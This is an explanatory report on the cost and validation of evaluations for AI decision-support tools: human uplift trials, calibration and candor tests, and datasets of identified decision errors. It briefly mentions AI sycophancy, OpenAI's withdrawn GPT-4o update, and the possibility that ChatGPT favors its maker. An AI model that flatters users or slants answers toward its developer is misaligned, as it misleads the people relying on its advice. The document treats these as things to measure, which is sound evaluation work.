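To measure uplift, the researchers also need a third group without AI, which brings the total to about 4,700 participants. The test would cost about $47,000 at $10 each, the amount CollabLLM's participants earned, or $470,000 with specialists who charge $100 for an hour. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer could easily afford the test, but many university groups could not.

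Validation would be more expensive because people may use advice differently when the decision is real. Researchers would have to check whether the models that helped most in the test also helped most in trials that followed real outcomes. If they compared only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Comparing five would reduce that to one in 120 but require outcome trials of all five, and even the second Penda study was too small to establish a benefit from a single model.

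A score that requires 1,560 people is no use as a reward for single replies. The recorded conversations could still help train a more realistic user simulator, which developers could use to train either an adviser or a customer service agent. A trial that also tested the AI alone would show where people made its answers worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found people often did in decision tasks. A company could respond by improving how people and the AI work together or by removing people from the task.

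### Testing calibration and candor

In the talk behind Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, Stuhlmüller proposed testing models for what he calls epistemic virtues. One test would check whether ChatGPT favors OpenAI when asked about AI companies. Others would track sycophancy across all the major models, count how often a model hedges so vaguely that nobody can tell what it means, and fact-check the claims in its answers. A calibration test would check whether events a model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

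Most of these tests need no participants, so they cost little. For calibration, a researcher might collect 400 independent forecasts of 70% about events whose outcomes are known. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 280 of the events should have happened. Luck would typically move the share that happened by 2.3 percentage points, so an error of five points or more would usually be noticeable. Vagueness is harder to score, because people have to agree on which phrases are too vague.

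To validate the tests, researchers would have to show that people make better decisions with models that score well. The evidence so far is only partly encouraging, because in the forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, even an assistant instructed to be overconfident made people more accurate.

Training on these tests would help agents too. An agent with well-calibrated confidence can recheck the parts of its work most likely to be wrong, and a trading program can use the same skill to decide how much to bet. Clear wording benefits people more, since a program that acts on its own estimates doesn't have to explain them. Stuhlmüller expects companies to change their models partly because the results would become widely known. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI did promise to test for sycophancy before each release, though the behavior had already become obvious without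 a public benchmark.

### Collecting bad decisions

Forethought suggests collecting datasets of identified errors to help build AI that stops people from making big mistakes. It also calls for robust evaluations of performance on important tasks, such as benchmarks for automated negotiation. An entry in a dataset of errors might record what a manager knew, what they decided and where their reasoning went wrong. Elicit's BioDecisionBench is a small example.

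If an expert needs ten hours to prepare a case and two reviewers need two hours each, a case costs $1,400 at $100 an hour, and 1,000 cases cost $1.4 million. The cost per case is within the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted for training environments.

Deciding what counts as an error is harder than paying for the work. Reviewers should judge the reasoning behind a decision before they learn the outcome, because knowing that a sensible decision turned out badly may lead them to see mistakes that weren't there. To validate the dataset, researchers could give a tool built with it to people facing new decisions and check whether they make fewer serious mistakes. They would also have to count false alarms, since a tool that flags everything will catch every error, but people will soon ignore it, as Penda's clinicians began to do.

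Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers whether companies would eventually build these tools anyway. It recommends choosing applications that the market rewards poorly, and predicts that good datasets will stay useful longer than software built around a particular model. It also addresses the concern that better tools could speed up AI in general, predicting little effect from tools such as negotiation software but more from tools that automate research.

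A dataset of errors would be the easiest of the three proposals to turn into training for agents. A set of cases with known mistakes, with a grader that checks whether a model finds them, is already a reinforcement learning environment. A model trained to spot flaws in a clinical trial plan could review a scientist's plan or check its own as it writes one. Keeping the cases private would make it harder to train agents on them. It would also protect the test from contamination, which is one reason OpenAI now favors privately written benchmarks. But developers of judgment-support tools couldn't train on the cases either, so they would lose the faster of Forethought's two routes to progress.
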